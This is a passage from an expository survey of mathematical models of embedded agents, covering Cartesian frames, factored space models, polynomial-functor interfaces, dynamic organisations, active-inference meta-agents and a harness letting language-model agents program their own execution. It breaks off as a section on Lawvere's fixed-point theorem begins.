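Adding options can therefore stop an agent from observing something. If the agent with the forecast gains a machine that makes it rain and an option that always leads to *ur*, the sun column contains a rainy world and the agent no longer observes rain. An agent facing a single column controls every property that some of its options satisfy and others don't. An agent with a single row controls nothing but observes everything, because observing a property here means being able to condition a choice on it, and with only one option, every conditional policy amounts to taking that option.

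Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, with the same world *m* in every row. Because every row contains *m*, the agent now controls nothing, though it can still ensure "meteor or umbrella". The same triviality means that the agent also counts as observing the meteor, which is odd because the agent never exists in *m*.

### Translating one frame into another

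A *morphism* from a frame (A, E, ·) to a frame (B, F, ⋆) consists of two functions, *g*: A → B and *h*: F → E, such that for all *a* and *f*

*a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f*

A morphism from one frame to another lets the first frame's agent stand in for the second's. The function *g* translates options forward and *h* translates environments backward. The equation requires an option paired with a translated environment to give the same world as the translated option paired with the original environment. This resembles a lens, except that the backward map does not depend on what the agent does. There is a morphism from the two-row umbrella frame to the four-row one, which keeps each option and leaves the weather unchanged. There is no morphism in the other direction, because it would also have to leave the weather unchanged, so the row *ur*, *ns* would need an identical row in the two-row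 frame, which has none. Garrabrant takes a morphism from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

Transposing the matrix swaps agent and environment and reverses every morphism. Cartesian frames share this symmetry with the formalism of Abel and colleagues but don't require an interface to be specified in advance.

Two rows with the same entry in every column are the same option as far as outcomes go. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild therefore count two frames as equivalent if they match once someone has deleted duplicate rows and columns. This relation, *biextensional equivalence*, is a kind of black-boxing, and it suits embedded agents better than the usual kind. Take again the two programs that always cooperate and differ only in a comment, and call them P and P′. Let one possible opponent always cooperate, and let another, X, cooperate only with the exact text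 of P:

| | always cooperates | X |
|---|---|---|
| P | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| P′ | both cooperate | only P′ cooperates |

The rows differ, so P and P′ remain distinct options. Without X's column, they would merge. How much of the agent's internals matters depends on what the possible environments can detect, and the modeller never has to put source code on a wire. This avoids one premise of the case against fixed interfaces, that other parts respond to an agent only through its behaviour at the interface. The agent also can't observe whether its opponent cooperates, because X's column is mixed. That seems correct, since a program cannot freely condition its move on something that depends on which program it is.

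Frames also allow changes in the level of detail. If a function *p*: W → V merges some worlds, applying it to every entry turns a frame over W into a coarser frame over V. In an example from Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, an agent chooses whether to ask for chocolate, and four environments differ in which fruit is available and whether there is any chocolate. If the coarse worlds differ only in how much the agent enjoys its snack, and it likes all fruit equally, the frame's four columns, one per environment, reduce to two.

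Coarsening can change what an agent observes without changing anything about the agent. If we keep only the weather in the two-by-two umbrella frame, both rows become "rain, sun" and merge into one. This leaves the agent with one option, and an agent with one option observes everything. The agent therefore observes rain in the coarse frame, although it could not in the detailed one.

### Teams and commitments

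Frames over the same worlds can be combined in several ways. In *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant imagines a mining robot, a drilling robot and an AI supervisor that can override them. In the *sum* C ⊕ D, the supervisor picks one robot and chooses its action. The options are those of either robot, and each environment is a pair of environments, one from each frame. In the *product* C & D, someone else picks the robot, so the supervisor needs an action ready for each. In the *tensor product* C ⊗ D, the supervisor controls both robots at once.

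The umbrella frames illustrate the product. The rain column alone is a small frame with the entries *ur* and *nr*, and the sun column is another with *us* and *ns*. Their product has two columns and four pairs of options, and it is the frame in which the agent knows the weather. Shah reports the general theorem that an agent observes a property if and only if splitting its frame by that property and taking the product of the pieces gives back the original frame.

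The tensor product is more complicated because each agent is part of the other's environment. Let Alice have the frame (A, E, ·) and Bob the frame (B, F, ⋆). An option for the team is a pair (*a*, *b*). An environment for the team consists of a function from A to F, which gives Bob's environment for each choice by Alice, and a function from B to E, which gives Alice's for each choice by Bob. For every pair (*a*, *b*), the two frames must yield the same world.

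Suppose Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to hold a party, and each world records all three votes. Jack and Kate each have two options and four environments, one for each combination of the other two people's votes. There are 16 functions from Jack's options to Kate's environments and 16 from Kate's options to Jack's environments, which makes 256 pairs. In only two of these pairs do both functions give the same world for every choice of Jack's and Kate's votes. Those two pairs correspond to Luke's two possible votes, so Luke's options can be recovered from Jack's and Kate's frames.

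This stops working when the worlds record only whether the party happens. Jack's environments reduce to three: the party always happens, it never happens, or it happens if and only if he votes for it. The tensor product of Jack and Kate has six distinct columns. Two are Luke's votes under majority rule, and the other four belong to voting systems in which one of the three people is a dictator. The coarse frames do not exclude such systems. The factory example had the same problem, since a single running time for each stage did not determine the total. Garrabrant introduces a *sub-tensor*, which keeps only some of the columns, but the modeller needs information from elsewhere to choose them.

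If one agent can ensure a property that another can prevent, their tensor product has no environments, and so no worlds. This means that an agent that controls anything cannot form a team with itself.

Game theorists usually divide the world into separate players, which makes it hard to represent an agent that is part of another. Garrabrant, in *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (2020), calls C's agent a *subagent* of D's if, for every environment *e* of C, there is a morphism (*g*, *h*) from C to D and an environment *f* of D such that *h*(*f*) = *e*. Equivalently, C's agent plays a game whose outcomes are the options of D's agent. A footballer is a subagent of the team because what the team does depends on the footballer and the teammates together.

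The definition also covers precommitment. An agent that resolves never to take certain options formally becomes an agent with fewer rows. If the agent that knows the weather commits to ignoring it, it deletes the two conditional policies, which leaves the two-by-two frame. It can then no longer observe rain, because observing rain consisted in having those policies.

Garrabrant regards the team member and the precommitted self as cases of one concept, though he later calls the first a multiplicative subagent and the second an additive subagent. In *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, he describes additive subagents as having fewer options and multiplicative subagents as having less refined ones. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild prove that every subagent can be built from these two kinds. C's agent is a subagent of D's exactly when D's agent can commit to some of its options so that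 C's agent is a multiplicative subagent of the resulting agent.

Shah illustrates the difference with Alice, who can cook or eat out. Suppose she knows three recipes and two restaurants, which gives her five options. If she commits to eating out, she has two. If she instead *externalises* the choice between cooking and eating out, the environment makes that choice and she needs a plan for either case. She then has six options, one for each pair of a recipe and a restaurant, and she observes whether she is cooking.

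A subagent need not be weaker or smaller than the agent it belongs to. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide. She is a subagent of the team of Alice and Bob, which chooses between cake and pie. But if she commits to not asking Bob, she becomes equivalent to that team, so the team is also a subagent of Alice. A category theorist who read the sequence pointed out that the standard categorical notion of a part, a subobject, appears to be stricter.

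Externalising gives the theory a notion of time. At the start of a chess game Alice, playing white, cannot observe Bob's first move, since her first move can't depend on it. If we externalise her first move, she can observe his, because all her remaining choices come after it. Externalising each of her moves in turn produces a sequence of frames in which she controls less and observes more. The line between agent and environment moves, while the worlds, which are whole games, stay the same. But the set of possible histories is fixed in advance, so this is different from a system that changes its own connections as it runs.

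### Several frames on one world

The example of the two robots with identical code shows how one world can have several frames. Here W is the set of four possible pairs of moves in the prisoner's dilemma, and we consider three frames over it.

| Agent | Options | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | cooperate, defect | the other robot cooperates or defects |
| Both robots as a team | all four pairs of moves | only one |
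| Their shared program | both cooperate, both defect | only one |

Each robot is a multiplicative subagent of the team. The shared program is an additive subagent of the team, because it is the team with a commitment to matching moves. Neither the single robot nor the program is a subagent of the other. We can compare their choices by coarsening the frames, replacing each world with the first robot's payoff. Defecting is then better in the single robot's frame, and cooperating is better in the program's frame. We can use the theory to state exactly how these analyses differ and what they share, but it has no rule for deciding which frame the robot should adopt.

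### Boundaries and frames

In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), Garrabrant distinguishes boundaries from frames, which people tend to conflate. Suppose the world consists of objects, such as atoms, each with various possible states. A *boundary* divides the set of objects into those inside the agent and those outside. A *frame*, in that essay's sense, factors the set of world states S as A × E, where A contains the possible states of the agent and E those of the environment. Every boundary yields a frame, because each state of the world combines a state of the inside objects with a state of the outside objects, but not every frame comes from a boundary.

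In the two-bit world from the previous section, the objects are the bits *a* and *e*, so the only boundary with something on each side separates *a* from *e*. The other two descriptions, which pair *b* = *a* XOR *e* with either *e* or *a*, are also frames, but neither corresponds to a boundary because *b* is not one of the objects.

Garrabrant prefers frames because he doubts that the world is already divided into the right objects. Dividing it into physical objects may work for a living organism, but he does not think it is enough for a gene, a meme or an algorithm, or for an organism whose environment is predicting it. An algorithm running on two machines is still one thing, so a boundary around either machine would not capture all of it.

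Garrabrant wrote the essay partly in response to a series on boundaries by Andrew Critch, one of the organisers of the 2021 summit. Critch's boundaries are thick, meaning that they have states of their own, as a cell membrane or skin does. One of his instalments defines them as directed *Markov blankets*, where a Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside independent. Garrabrant translates this into frames using continuous functions, such as the temperature along a metal rod. The left part of the rod is the agent, the right part is the environment, and the point where they meet is the boundary. The two parts cannot vary independently because they must have the same temperature where they meet. Once that temperature is fixed, any temperature profile on the left that is consistent with it can be combined with any such profile on the right.

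Critch replied that he too wanted to cover boundaries that don't follow physical objects, such as social ones. He proposed calling pieces of the set of objects "parts" and pieces of the state space "factors", and wrote a boundary in the state space as a factor B in V × B × E. Garrabrant agreed completely, so the dispute over objects was largely about words. They still differ in purpose, as another commenter pointed out and Critch endorsed. Critch wants a condition that helps identify when a system contains an agent, so his definition should not apply to a gas in thermal equilibrium. Garrabrant's framework is a language for describing divisions, so it should apply to the gas as well.

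### Limits, and factored space models

Shah therefore warned readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. Any function from A × E to W is a frame. He illustrates this with an atmosphere that "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and ice sheets that "choose" whether to melt. The climate is hot if both happen, cool if neither does and neutral otherwise. The atmosphere can ensure that the climate is at least neutral and can prevent it from being hot, but it controls nothing. The definitions apply to the atmosphere just as they do to a person with an umbrella. The framework therefore meets half of the first test, whether the line between agent and environment can be derived or changed. A theorist can change the line and calculate the consequences, but has to supply the initial line. Garrabrant acknowledges this, writing that frames "adopt the basic conceit" of dualistic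 agents such as AIXI and treat it as a description imposed on a more embedded world.

A Cartesian frame also assumes that the agent is free to choose. Shah notes that frames take choice as fundamental, so they cannot be applied directly to deterministic physical laws. The two-bit world has only one history when it starts in state 01. If an agent is a deterministic program with a given input, it takes one row, and the function · assigns worlds to the rows it does not take. Garrabrant describes the main problem of decision theory as how to think of the world as a function of one's actions, and says that factoring the world into agent and environment does this. Anyone who can write down the matrix has therefore already solved the problem that Emmy faces.

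Frames contain no beliefs. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild leave a probability measure over environments to future work, and without one the theory cannot even express that an agent maximises expected utility. They expect utilities to be easier to add. An agent in a frame also has no self-model, because each row is a way the agent can be, but nothing in the definition makes a row represent anything. The worlds could not include a complete record of how to divide them into agent and environment, because W cannot contain a different world for every frame over W. Each subset S of W gives a different frame, with the members of S as rows and a single column, and Georg Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members.

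Garrabrant soon turned from frames to a related structure, the finite factored set. In *Finite Factored Sets*, a talk at the Topos Institute, he said that one of his aims was a theory of agents embedded in the environment they optimise. He hoped at first to discover the one true factorisation beneath the world's variables. By 2022 he no longer thought it would be that simple, and wanted to be able to reason with several frames that have no factorisation that refines them all.

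*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) recasts the theory for probability and causality. A *factored space* is a finite set of outcomes Ω written as a product of factors, Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ. A variable is any function on Ω, and its *history* is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Conditioning on an event can enlarge a history. For example, if the factors are two independent coins, the history of the first coin is normally just that coin, but given that both landed the same way, it includes both. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories share no factor. The central theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. The theorem also has a conditional form.

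Causal graphs, the usual tool, have trouble with variables that other variables determine, which motivates factored space models. Let X be a list of numbers, Y their average, and Z the average plus some noise. Once either X or Y is known, the other gives no further information about Z. No causal graph has exactly these independences, because the rule for reading independence from a graph would then also make Z independent of X and Y together, which is false. Factored space models can treat a detailed description and its summary as variables on the same footing, as with gas particles and temperature. This is useful for embedded agents because an agent is a large-scale pattern in small-scale components.

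Probabilities also give evidence about where to divide a world, which frames alone cannot do. Suppose the bits *a* and *e* start out independent, and each is 1 with probability 0.9. If *e* is 0, then *b* is 1 with probability 0.9, and if *e* is 1, that probability is 0.1. So *b* is dependent on *e*, and likewise on *a*, and only the division into *a* and *e* gives independent factors. But this evidence does not identify an agent. One step later, *a* has taken the old value of *e* and *b* the old value of *a*, so the independent pair is now *a* and *b*. Factored space models may also have many factorisations for one distribution, including a trivial one with a single factor, and the definitions of these models do not mention agents.

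In 2025, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* still listed a precise mathematical construction of reference frames as a next step. The paper uses "reference frame" to mean all the arbitrary commitments an observer relies on when calling something an agent. A Cartesian frame makes one of these commitments precise, the choice of where to draw the boundary between agent and environment.

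## Interfaces and connections that change while the system runs

A theorist can redraw a Cartesian frame, but the agent inside it cannot. Real agents change their own connections all the time. People close their eyes, pick up tools and hang up on callers, and programs open network connections and start copies of themselves. Category theorists represent such changes with *polynomial functors*. How well this works depends on which of three claims one wants to express:

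- The wiring changes with the state of the system.
- An agent's output selects the wiring.
- An agent predicts what a change in its own wiring would do.

Wiring can change with the state of a system without any agent involved, as when a fuse blows in a circuit. An agent can also select the wiring, as when someone mutes a caller. Someone who decides not to mute the caller, because they might miss a question, is predicting the effect of the change.

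### Inputs that depend on what the system shows

A Moore machine accepts the same set of inputs whatever it is showing. A polynomial interface drops this requirement. It has a set of *positions*, which are the things the system can show, and each position has its own set of *directions*, which are the inputs the system can receive there. Spivak (2020), in *Poly*, writes such an interface as a polynomial in a variable *y*:

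*p* = Σ *y*^(*p*[*i*])

The sum has one term for each position *i*, and the exponent *p*[*i*] is the set of directions at *i*. When the sets are finite, writing their sizes is enough.

Take a camera with a shutter. When the shutter is open, the camera accepts light or dark. When it is closed, the camera accepts only one trivial input, a tick that carries no information and lets a step of time pass. The interface is

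*y*² + *y*

The polynomial *y*^2 + *y* has two terms because there are two positions, and the exponents 2 and 1 count the inputs at each. People have interfaces of this kind too. In the talk *Dynamic Interfaces and Arrangements*, Spivak (2022) points out that more of the world can act on a person whose eyes are open. A Moore machine with outputs O and inputs I has a fixed interface, the polynomial O*y*^I, in which every exponent is the same. A position with exponent zero has no inputs, so a system that reaches it cannot continue, which is a crude way to represent a destroyed agent.

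A system on the interface *p* is a *coalgebra*, which consists of a set of states S and a function

β: S → *p*(S)

Here *p*(S) is the result of putting the set S in place of *y*. An element of it is a position together with a choice of next state for each direction at that position. So β specifies, for every state, what the system shows and how it responds to each input that it can receive while showing it. For example, a camera with the states "ready" and "resting" could have

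β(ready) = (open; light ↦ resting, dark ↦ ready)

β(resting) = (closed; tick ↦ ready)

This camera keeps its shutter open until it catches some light, closes it for one step and opens it again. When S has two states, *p*(S) has 2² + 2 = 6 elements, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible two-state cameras. None of them responds to light while the shutter is closed, because the definition gives each closed state only one next state.

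Spivak calls systems like this *mode-dependent*. A Moore machine can imitate them. For example, a modeller can let the camera receive light or dark in both positions and have it ignore the difference when the shutter is closed. The same method works for any polynomial interface in which every position has at least one direction. Each input to the imitation supplies one direction for every position, and the machine uses the one that applies. The advantage of the polynomial interface *y*² + *y* is that it guarantees the closed camera ignores light, whereas in the imitation someone has to check this.

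### Outputs that select a connection

We connect systems with maps between polynomials. A map φ from *p* to *q* sends each position *i* of *p* to a position φ(*i*) of *q*, and each direction of *q* at φ(*i*) back to a direction of *p* at *i*. A lens is the special case in which the exponents don't vary. Two systems with interfaces *p* and *q*, placed side by side, have the combined interface *p* ⊗ *q*, whose positions are pairs of positions and whose directions are pairs of directions. A wiring diagram is a map from the combined interface of the parts to the interface of the whole.

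The backward part of a map can depend on what the parts are showing, so a single map can contain several wirings. In an example from Spivak, a company buys widgets from one of two suppliers. If W is the set of possible widgets, the company has the interface 2*y*^W, because it shows 1 or 2 and receives a widget. Each supplier has the interface W*y*, because it shows a widget and receives only a tick. The whole arrangement is a map

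2*y*^W ⊗ W*y* ⊗ W*y* → *y*

where *y* is the interface of a closed system. Its backward part delivers a widget to the company:

(1, *w*₁, *w*₂) ↦ *w*₁

(2, *w*₁, *w*₂) ↦ *w*₂

The company therefore gets its widget from whichever supplier it names. In Spivak's other example, a person attaches one machine part to another. An unattached part still has an input port, so the modeller has to supply a default value for that port.

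Under these definitions, an agent's output can select its wiring. But the map is a fixed rule, and the company can only choose among the options the rule contains.

### Wiring as a state

For two interfaces *p* and *q*, there is a third interface [*p*, *q*], the *internal hom*, whose positions are the ways of connecting *p* to *q*:

[*p*, *q*] = Σ *y*^(Σ *q*[φ(*i*)])

The outer sum has one term for each map φ from *p* to *q*, and the inner sum runs over the positions *i* of *p*. A system with this interface outputs an entire wiring. Its input is a pair (*i*, *j*), where *i* is the inner system's output and *j* is what the outside sends back. The system can therefore use everything that flows through the connection to choose the next one.

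Suppose widgets are either good or faulty. The two suppliers together have the interface 4*y*, because they can show four pairs of widgets. A buyer passes one widget on to a shop, so the outer interface is 2*y*. A map from 4*y* to 2*y* amounts to a function from four pairs to two kinds of widget. There are 2⁴ = 16 of these, and each can receive four inputs, so

[4*y*, 2*y*] = 16*y*⁴

Two of the 16 connections are "pass on the widget from supplier 1" and "pass on the widget from supplier 2". Others make no sense as supply chains, such as the one that delivers a good widget whatever the suppliers send, so the modeller has to exclude them.

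A buyer has two states. In state 1 it connects supplier 1 to the shop, and it moves to state 2 if that supplier's widget is faulty. State 2 works the same way with the suppliers exchanged. The wiring therefore depends on the buyer's state, which depends on what has flowed through the wiring. Spivak (2021), in *Learners' Languages*, compares such a system to an officer in charge of an organisation, who sees what the employees do and how the world responds and then rearranges the organisation. An ordinary wiring diagram is the special case with only one state.

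The buyer could also be a separate box beside the suppliers, with an output that works a switch. Its interface would be *r* = 2*y*⁴, since it names one of two suppliers and sees four possible pairs of widgets. Spivak gives a proof that these two descriptions always match. For any interfaces *r*, *p* and *q*, the maps

*r* ⊗ *p* → *q*

correspond exactly to the maps

*r* → [*p*, *q*]

A box whose output selects the wiring can always be redescribed as a box whose output is the wiring, and vice versa. Polynomial functors therefore support both the claim that wiring changes with the state and the claim that an output selects the wiring. They treat the two as the same kind of fact, so the mathematics does not distinguish a buyer choosing a supplier from a fuse blowing.

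### Organisations that learn

Changing connections raise the question of whether an organisation whose parts each rewire themselves also rewires itself in the same way. Shapiro and Spivak (2022), in *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories*, treat a coalgebra on [*p*, *q*] as an arrow from *p* to *q*. They compose it with an arrow from *q* to *r* by running both at once. Each state of the composite is a pair of states, one from each arrow, and its connection is the composite of their two connections. Each component updates in response to the signals that pass through it. They state that these arrows obey the laws of composition, up to a relabelling of states, and they call the structure **Org**.

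In a *dynamic category*, each object has a polynomial interface, each arrow connects interfaces, and the signals that flow through an arrow can turn it into another arrow. Updating a composite must give the same result as composing the updated pieces. A *dynamic operad* is the version for arrangements that combine many parts into one. Showing that a given system satisfies either definition requires a proof.

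Shapiro and Spivak prove it for a prediction market. A market has N members and a finite set of possible outcomes. Each member announces a probability for every outcome, and none of these may be zero. The market's state is a list of numbers μ₁, …, μ_N that add up to 1, where μᵢ is its trust in member *i*. If γᵢ(*x*) is member *i*'s probability for outcome *x*, the market announces the weighted average Σ μᵢγᵢ(*x*). Once *x* happens, the market tells every member and changes its trust to

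μᵢ′ = μᵢγᵢ(*x*) / Σ μⱼγⱼ(*x*)

Suppose two members start with trust ½ each and give rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The market's forecast is then 0.6. If it rains, trust shifts to ⅔ and ⅓. The market's forecast for the next day will be about 0.67 if both members repeat their forecasts.

A member may itself be a market. Let member *i* have trust νᵢⱼ in its own member *j*, who gave the outcome the probability γᵢⱼ(*x*). Let *g*ᵢ be the probability that member *i* announced for this outcome, and let *g* be the probability that the whole market announced. After the update, the outer market's trust in *i* is μᵢ*g*ᵢ/*g*, and *i*'s trust in *j* is νᵢⱼγᵢⱼ(*x*)/*g*ᵢ. To find how much weight the whole market gives to *j*, we multiply the two:

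(μᵢ*g*ᵢ/*g*) × (νᵢⱼγᵢⱼ(*x*)/*g*ᵢ) = μᵢνᵢⱼγᵢⱼ(*x*)/*g*

The term *g*ᵢ cancels, leaving the trust that one large market would have in *j* if it dealt with everyone directly. An analyst can therefore treat a sub-market as a single member and still get the learning right. Many plausible rules fail this requirement. For example, if trust grew with the square of each probability, *g*ᵢ would not cancel, and the outcome would depend on how people were grouped.

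The other example is gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The arrows are functions with adjustable parameters, and the signal that flows back is a correction to the output. Each update moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Shapiro and Spivak prove that joining gradient descenders in series or in parallel produces another gradient descender.

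Both theorems concern a limited kind of change. Every probability is positive, so trust in a member can shrink but never reach zero, and the market never disconnects anyone. An update also cannot add a member, because a dynamic operad has a separate set of states for each number of parts, and updates stay within one set. An agent that divides in two while it runs does not fit this framework unless the modeller includes a dormant second part from the start.

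### Agents that change their own structure

*Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) describes agents that, unlike the market, have plans. It combines polynomial interfaces with *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent has a *generative model* that assigns probabilities to what it will observe after each action. The agent chooses actions that minimise *expected free energy*, which roughly measures how far the situation it infers will be from the one it expects under its model. Smithe asks how to model an agent as it gets on a bicycle, which standard active inference has no canonical way to do.

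A polynomial interface lets the available actions depend on what the agent observes. Suppose an agent observes whether it is on foot or on a bicycle. On foot it can walk or mount, and on the bicycle it can pedal, brake or dismount. The positions of the agent's model are observations and the directions are actions, so the model's interface is *p* = *y*² + *y*³. The agent also needs a controller to supply the actions. Smithe gives the controller the interface [*p*, *y*], which here is 6*y*². Each of the six positions is a choice of one action for when the agent is on foot and one for when it is on the bicycle, and the two inputs indicate which of these applies. Together the model and the controller form a closed system, which the agent can run forward to see where a plan leads.

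Smithe defines an agent as such a pair. If the model has states S, the controller's states are probability distributions over S, which represent the agent's beliefs. The controller's output is the agent's policy, and its update rule performs inference. A plan to pedal before mounting is not a valid sequence of actions, so software could reject it before the agent moves. Smithe also replaces the interface *y* with more complicated ones to describe agents that manage other agents by passing actions down to them and receiving their observations.

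The most ambitious proposal is Smithe's *meta-agent*, whose actions are changes of structure. A structure is an interface with a generative model on it. A change from one structure to another consists of a map between the interfaces and a compatible map between the models. Smithe gathers all structures and changes into one category and builds the meta-agent's interface from this category. Each of the meta-agent's observations consists of the current structure and an observation that an agent with that structure could make. Its available actions are all the changes that start from that structure, so its plans are sequences of changes. If a meta-agent minimises free energy, Smithe writes, "one might imagine that such an agent would seek a structure" that explains what it observes.

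Smithe's extended abstract gives definitions and shows how ordinary active inference fits them, but it contains no theorem about what a meta-agent would do. The definitions also raise difficulties that a full theory would have to deal with, including how an agent gains new abilities. A change must translate every action in the new interface back into an action in the old one, and the two models must agree about the effects. Suppose a pedestrian that can walk or wait changes to a structure in which it can also pedal a bicycle. If it carries its beliefs over, then according to the new model pedalling will have exactly the effects that walking or waiting had in the old one. Several changes in a row don't help, because they compose into a single change. The new model may contain other states in which pedalling is different, but an agent that starts from carried-over beliefs will never reach them.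 The definitions therefore suit a bicycle mode that the modeller included from the start better than one that the agent discovers.

There are also too many structures to form a set, so the modeller has to restrict the list of structures before the list can define an interface. If the list contains only finite interfaces with finite models, it is still infinitely long, so the meta-agent's own interface is infinite and is missing from the list. The meta-agent can then redesign other agents but not itself. A list of programs might avoid this problem, because a finite program can describe an infinite interface.

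Smithe announced a full paper, but none seems to have appeared by October 2026. In September 2024, Smithe, Spivak and Sophie Libkind took part in *ACT2Infer* (2024), a Topos Institute workshop on category theory and active inference. A month later, Libkind and Spivak (2024) published *Dynamic task delegation for hierarchical agents*, which is about delegation rather than active inference. It describes agents that carry out a task by handing smaller tasks to subordinates. Positions are now tasks, and directions are possible outcomes. In one example, an agent has to choose a bit. It asks two subordinates, returns their answer if they agree, and asks a third if they don't. Such a plan is a flowchart in which earlier outcomes determine whom to ask next, and the agent can revise the flowchart after each use. Libkind and Spivak prove that these flowcharts can be nested inside one another and remain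 compatible with **Org**. They also prove that **Org** has internal homs of its own, so one changing system can control how another changes. The list of subordinates that a flowchart can call on stays the same.

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses polynomial interfaces to compare software agents with gene regulatory networks, and claims only that both can be described as coalgebras. In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) build a category whose objects are agent architectures and whose arrows are translations between them. Theorists make these translations to compare designs, and no agent in the paper follows them from one architecture to another. The category therefore differs from the category of structures that a meta-agent explores. In one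 example, a doctor learns that what seemed to be one disease is really two, which reorganises the doctor's knowledge but leaves the routine of observing, deciding, acting and evaluating unchanged. The plans for future work include active inference and a category in which agents themselves evolve.

### Predicting the effect of a change

The buyer that drops a supplier after one faulty widget doesn't predict anything. Suppose instead that the buyer counts the faulty widgets from each supplier. It sees both suppliers' widgets at every step, so it can estimate how often each one's are faulty and connect the better supplier to the shop. This buyer is still a coalgebra on 16*y*⁴. It is natural to describe it as predicting what a switch would do, but prediction is not part of the definition of a coalgebra. Another buyer might make the same connections in every case by following a huge table of instructions.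 The two would have the same behaviour, and black-boxing would make them the same system.

Smithe's definition does better because it separates a model of what will happen from the controller that uses it. If the agent's actions are changes of wiring, it can run the model forward under each of them and compare the results. This gives a meaning to the claim that an agent predicts the effect of rewiring itself, but the predictions may still be wrong. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) says that the generative model in active inference ought to have the same interface as the process it models. An agent that loses an arm in an unforeseen accident then has a model of the wrong type, and it compares only actions it can no longer take.

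The buyer's predictions are also easy because its suppliers go on producing the same widgets whichever one it picks. When an embedded agent rewires itself, other agents that can read it may respond to the change, and its own later decisions will come from the rewired version. To predict accurately, the agent then needs a model of itself, including the part that makes predictions. Neither Shapiro and Spivak nor Smithe proves that such a model exists.

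### The menu of interfaces

A critic can object that the agent still has an interface that somebody fixed in advance. Even [*p*, *q*] contains only the connections that *p* and *q* allow. A camera with interface *y*² + *y* can open and close its shutter, but it can't acquire a microphone. The critic might add that, since a Moore machine can imitate any such system, a changing interface is only a large fixed one with some inputs turned off.

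Current experiments with active inference work this way. The agent in *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) learns how many contexts it has to deal with. Its model starts with spare "reserve" slots, and only those that keep explaining a recurring pattern acquire their own content. The number of slots limits what the agent can learn.

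The best reply is that, once the ports are fixed, a fixed menu can still include every way to rewire them. Shapiro and Spivak construct, for any interface, a system whose states are all the possible schedules for changing connections, where each new connection may depend on everything that has flowed so far. Every other dynamic structure of the same kind on that interface maps into this one in exactly one way.

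*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) makes a similar answer precise without using category theory. Language-model agents usually run inside a *harness*, a program that sets the model's next prompt after each reply. The paper describes this arrangement as a machine with a set of states, a function that gives the prompt for each state, and a function that turns a state and the model's reply into the next state. Apart from the possibility that it halts or runs forever, this is a Moore machine whose outputs are prompts and whose inputs are replies. In most systems, the model's reply can select only from what O'Connor calls "a fixed menu of successor states". The alternative is to run each reply as a program that determines what the next prompt contains, which tools to use and whether to start further copies of the model.

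O'Connor proves that this removes the menu in a specific sense. The machine contains a copy of itself that the model cannot tell apart from the original. For each state in that copy, there is a reply that leads directly to it from the state in which the harness prompts the model and runs its reply. There is also a reply that leads to each state in a copy of any other computable machine with the same prompts and replies. The model can therefore install any computable way of organising its own future steps without the interface changing.

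O'Connor tested how well six models use this freedom without special training for it. Each solved at least 12 of 32 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a set of problems for agents that work on a command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mostly used its programs to discard old material from its context and to chain tool calls. Agents tried to delegate work to other copies only twice, and both attempts probably did harm. When O'Connor asked GPT-5.4 to organise several copies of itself, it succeeded in all eight trials of a sealed-bid auction, seven of eight games of twenty questions, and four of eight games of telephone, in which copies rephrase a sentence in turn. In a harder version, where the copies worked at the same time, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 22. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that GPT-5.4 was limited by its skill rather than by the options available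 to it.

The reply covers organisation better than it covers contact with the world. In O'Connor's system, the user still decides which functions with outside effects a program may call, such as those that write files, and no reply can add a function that the harness doesn't offer. A modeller could allow for every possible sensor by giving the agent a port that accepts any string of bits. That port would cover the microphone, but the interface would no longer guarantee anything about which inputs arrive when, and that guarantee was the reason for using *y*² + *y* instead of a Moore machine.

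## What self-reference forbids: Lawvere's fixed-point theorem

In O'Connor's system, a model's reply is both text and a program, so one wire carries both data and behaviour. Any framework in which agents respond to how other agents behave similarly needs an object whose elements are ways of behaving. In 1969, F. William Lawvere published a theorem that limits how much of its own behaviour such an object can contain. Cantor's theorem on the sizes of sets, Russell's paradox and the undecidability of the halting problem all follow from it.

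### Behaviours as an object

For two sets A and Y, write Y^A for the set of all functions from A to Y. The notation matches the count: if A has three elements and Y has two, there are 2³ = 8 functions. Category theorists define the same thing without mentioning elements. An *exponential object* is an object Y^A with an evaluation map

ev: Y^A × A → Y

which applies a behaviour to an input. For every map *u*: X × A → Y, there must be exactly one map *û*: X → Y^A such that applying *û*(*x*) to *a* gives *u*(*x*, *a*). In other words, a table with rows labelled by X and columns labelled by A amounts to a map that sends each label to the function in its row. Programmers call the step from *u* to *û* *currying*.

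A category is *cartesian closed* if it has finite products and all exponentials. A product A × B has projections onto A and B, and a map into it is the same as a pair of maps, one into A and one into B. Pairing the identity with itself gives a copying map from A to A × A, which sends *x* to (*x*, *x*). Finite products also include an object 1 that has exactly one map to it from every object. A *point* of A is a map from 1 to A, which in the category of sets is an element. A cartesian closed category is therefore a closed category in which every wire can fork, using the copying map, or end, using the map to 1. The internal hom [*p*, *q*] is the analogue of an exponential for polynomial interfaces placed side by side.

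Currying turns any table into a map to Y^A, but it doesn't guarantee that every function appears as a row. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2026) illustrates this with A = Y = {0, 1} and the table *a* XOR *x*. If we write a function as its values at 0 and 1, then row 0 is 01 and row 1 is 10. The constant functions 00 and 11 are also in Y^A, but neither is a row.

### The theorem and its proof

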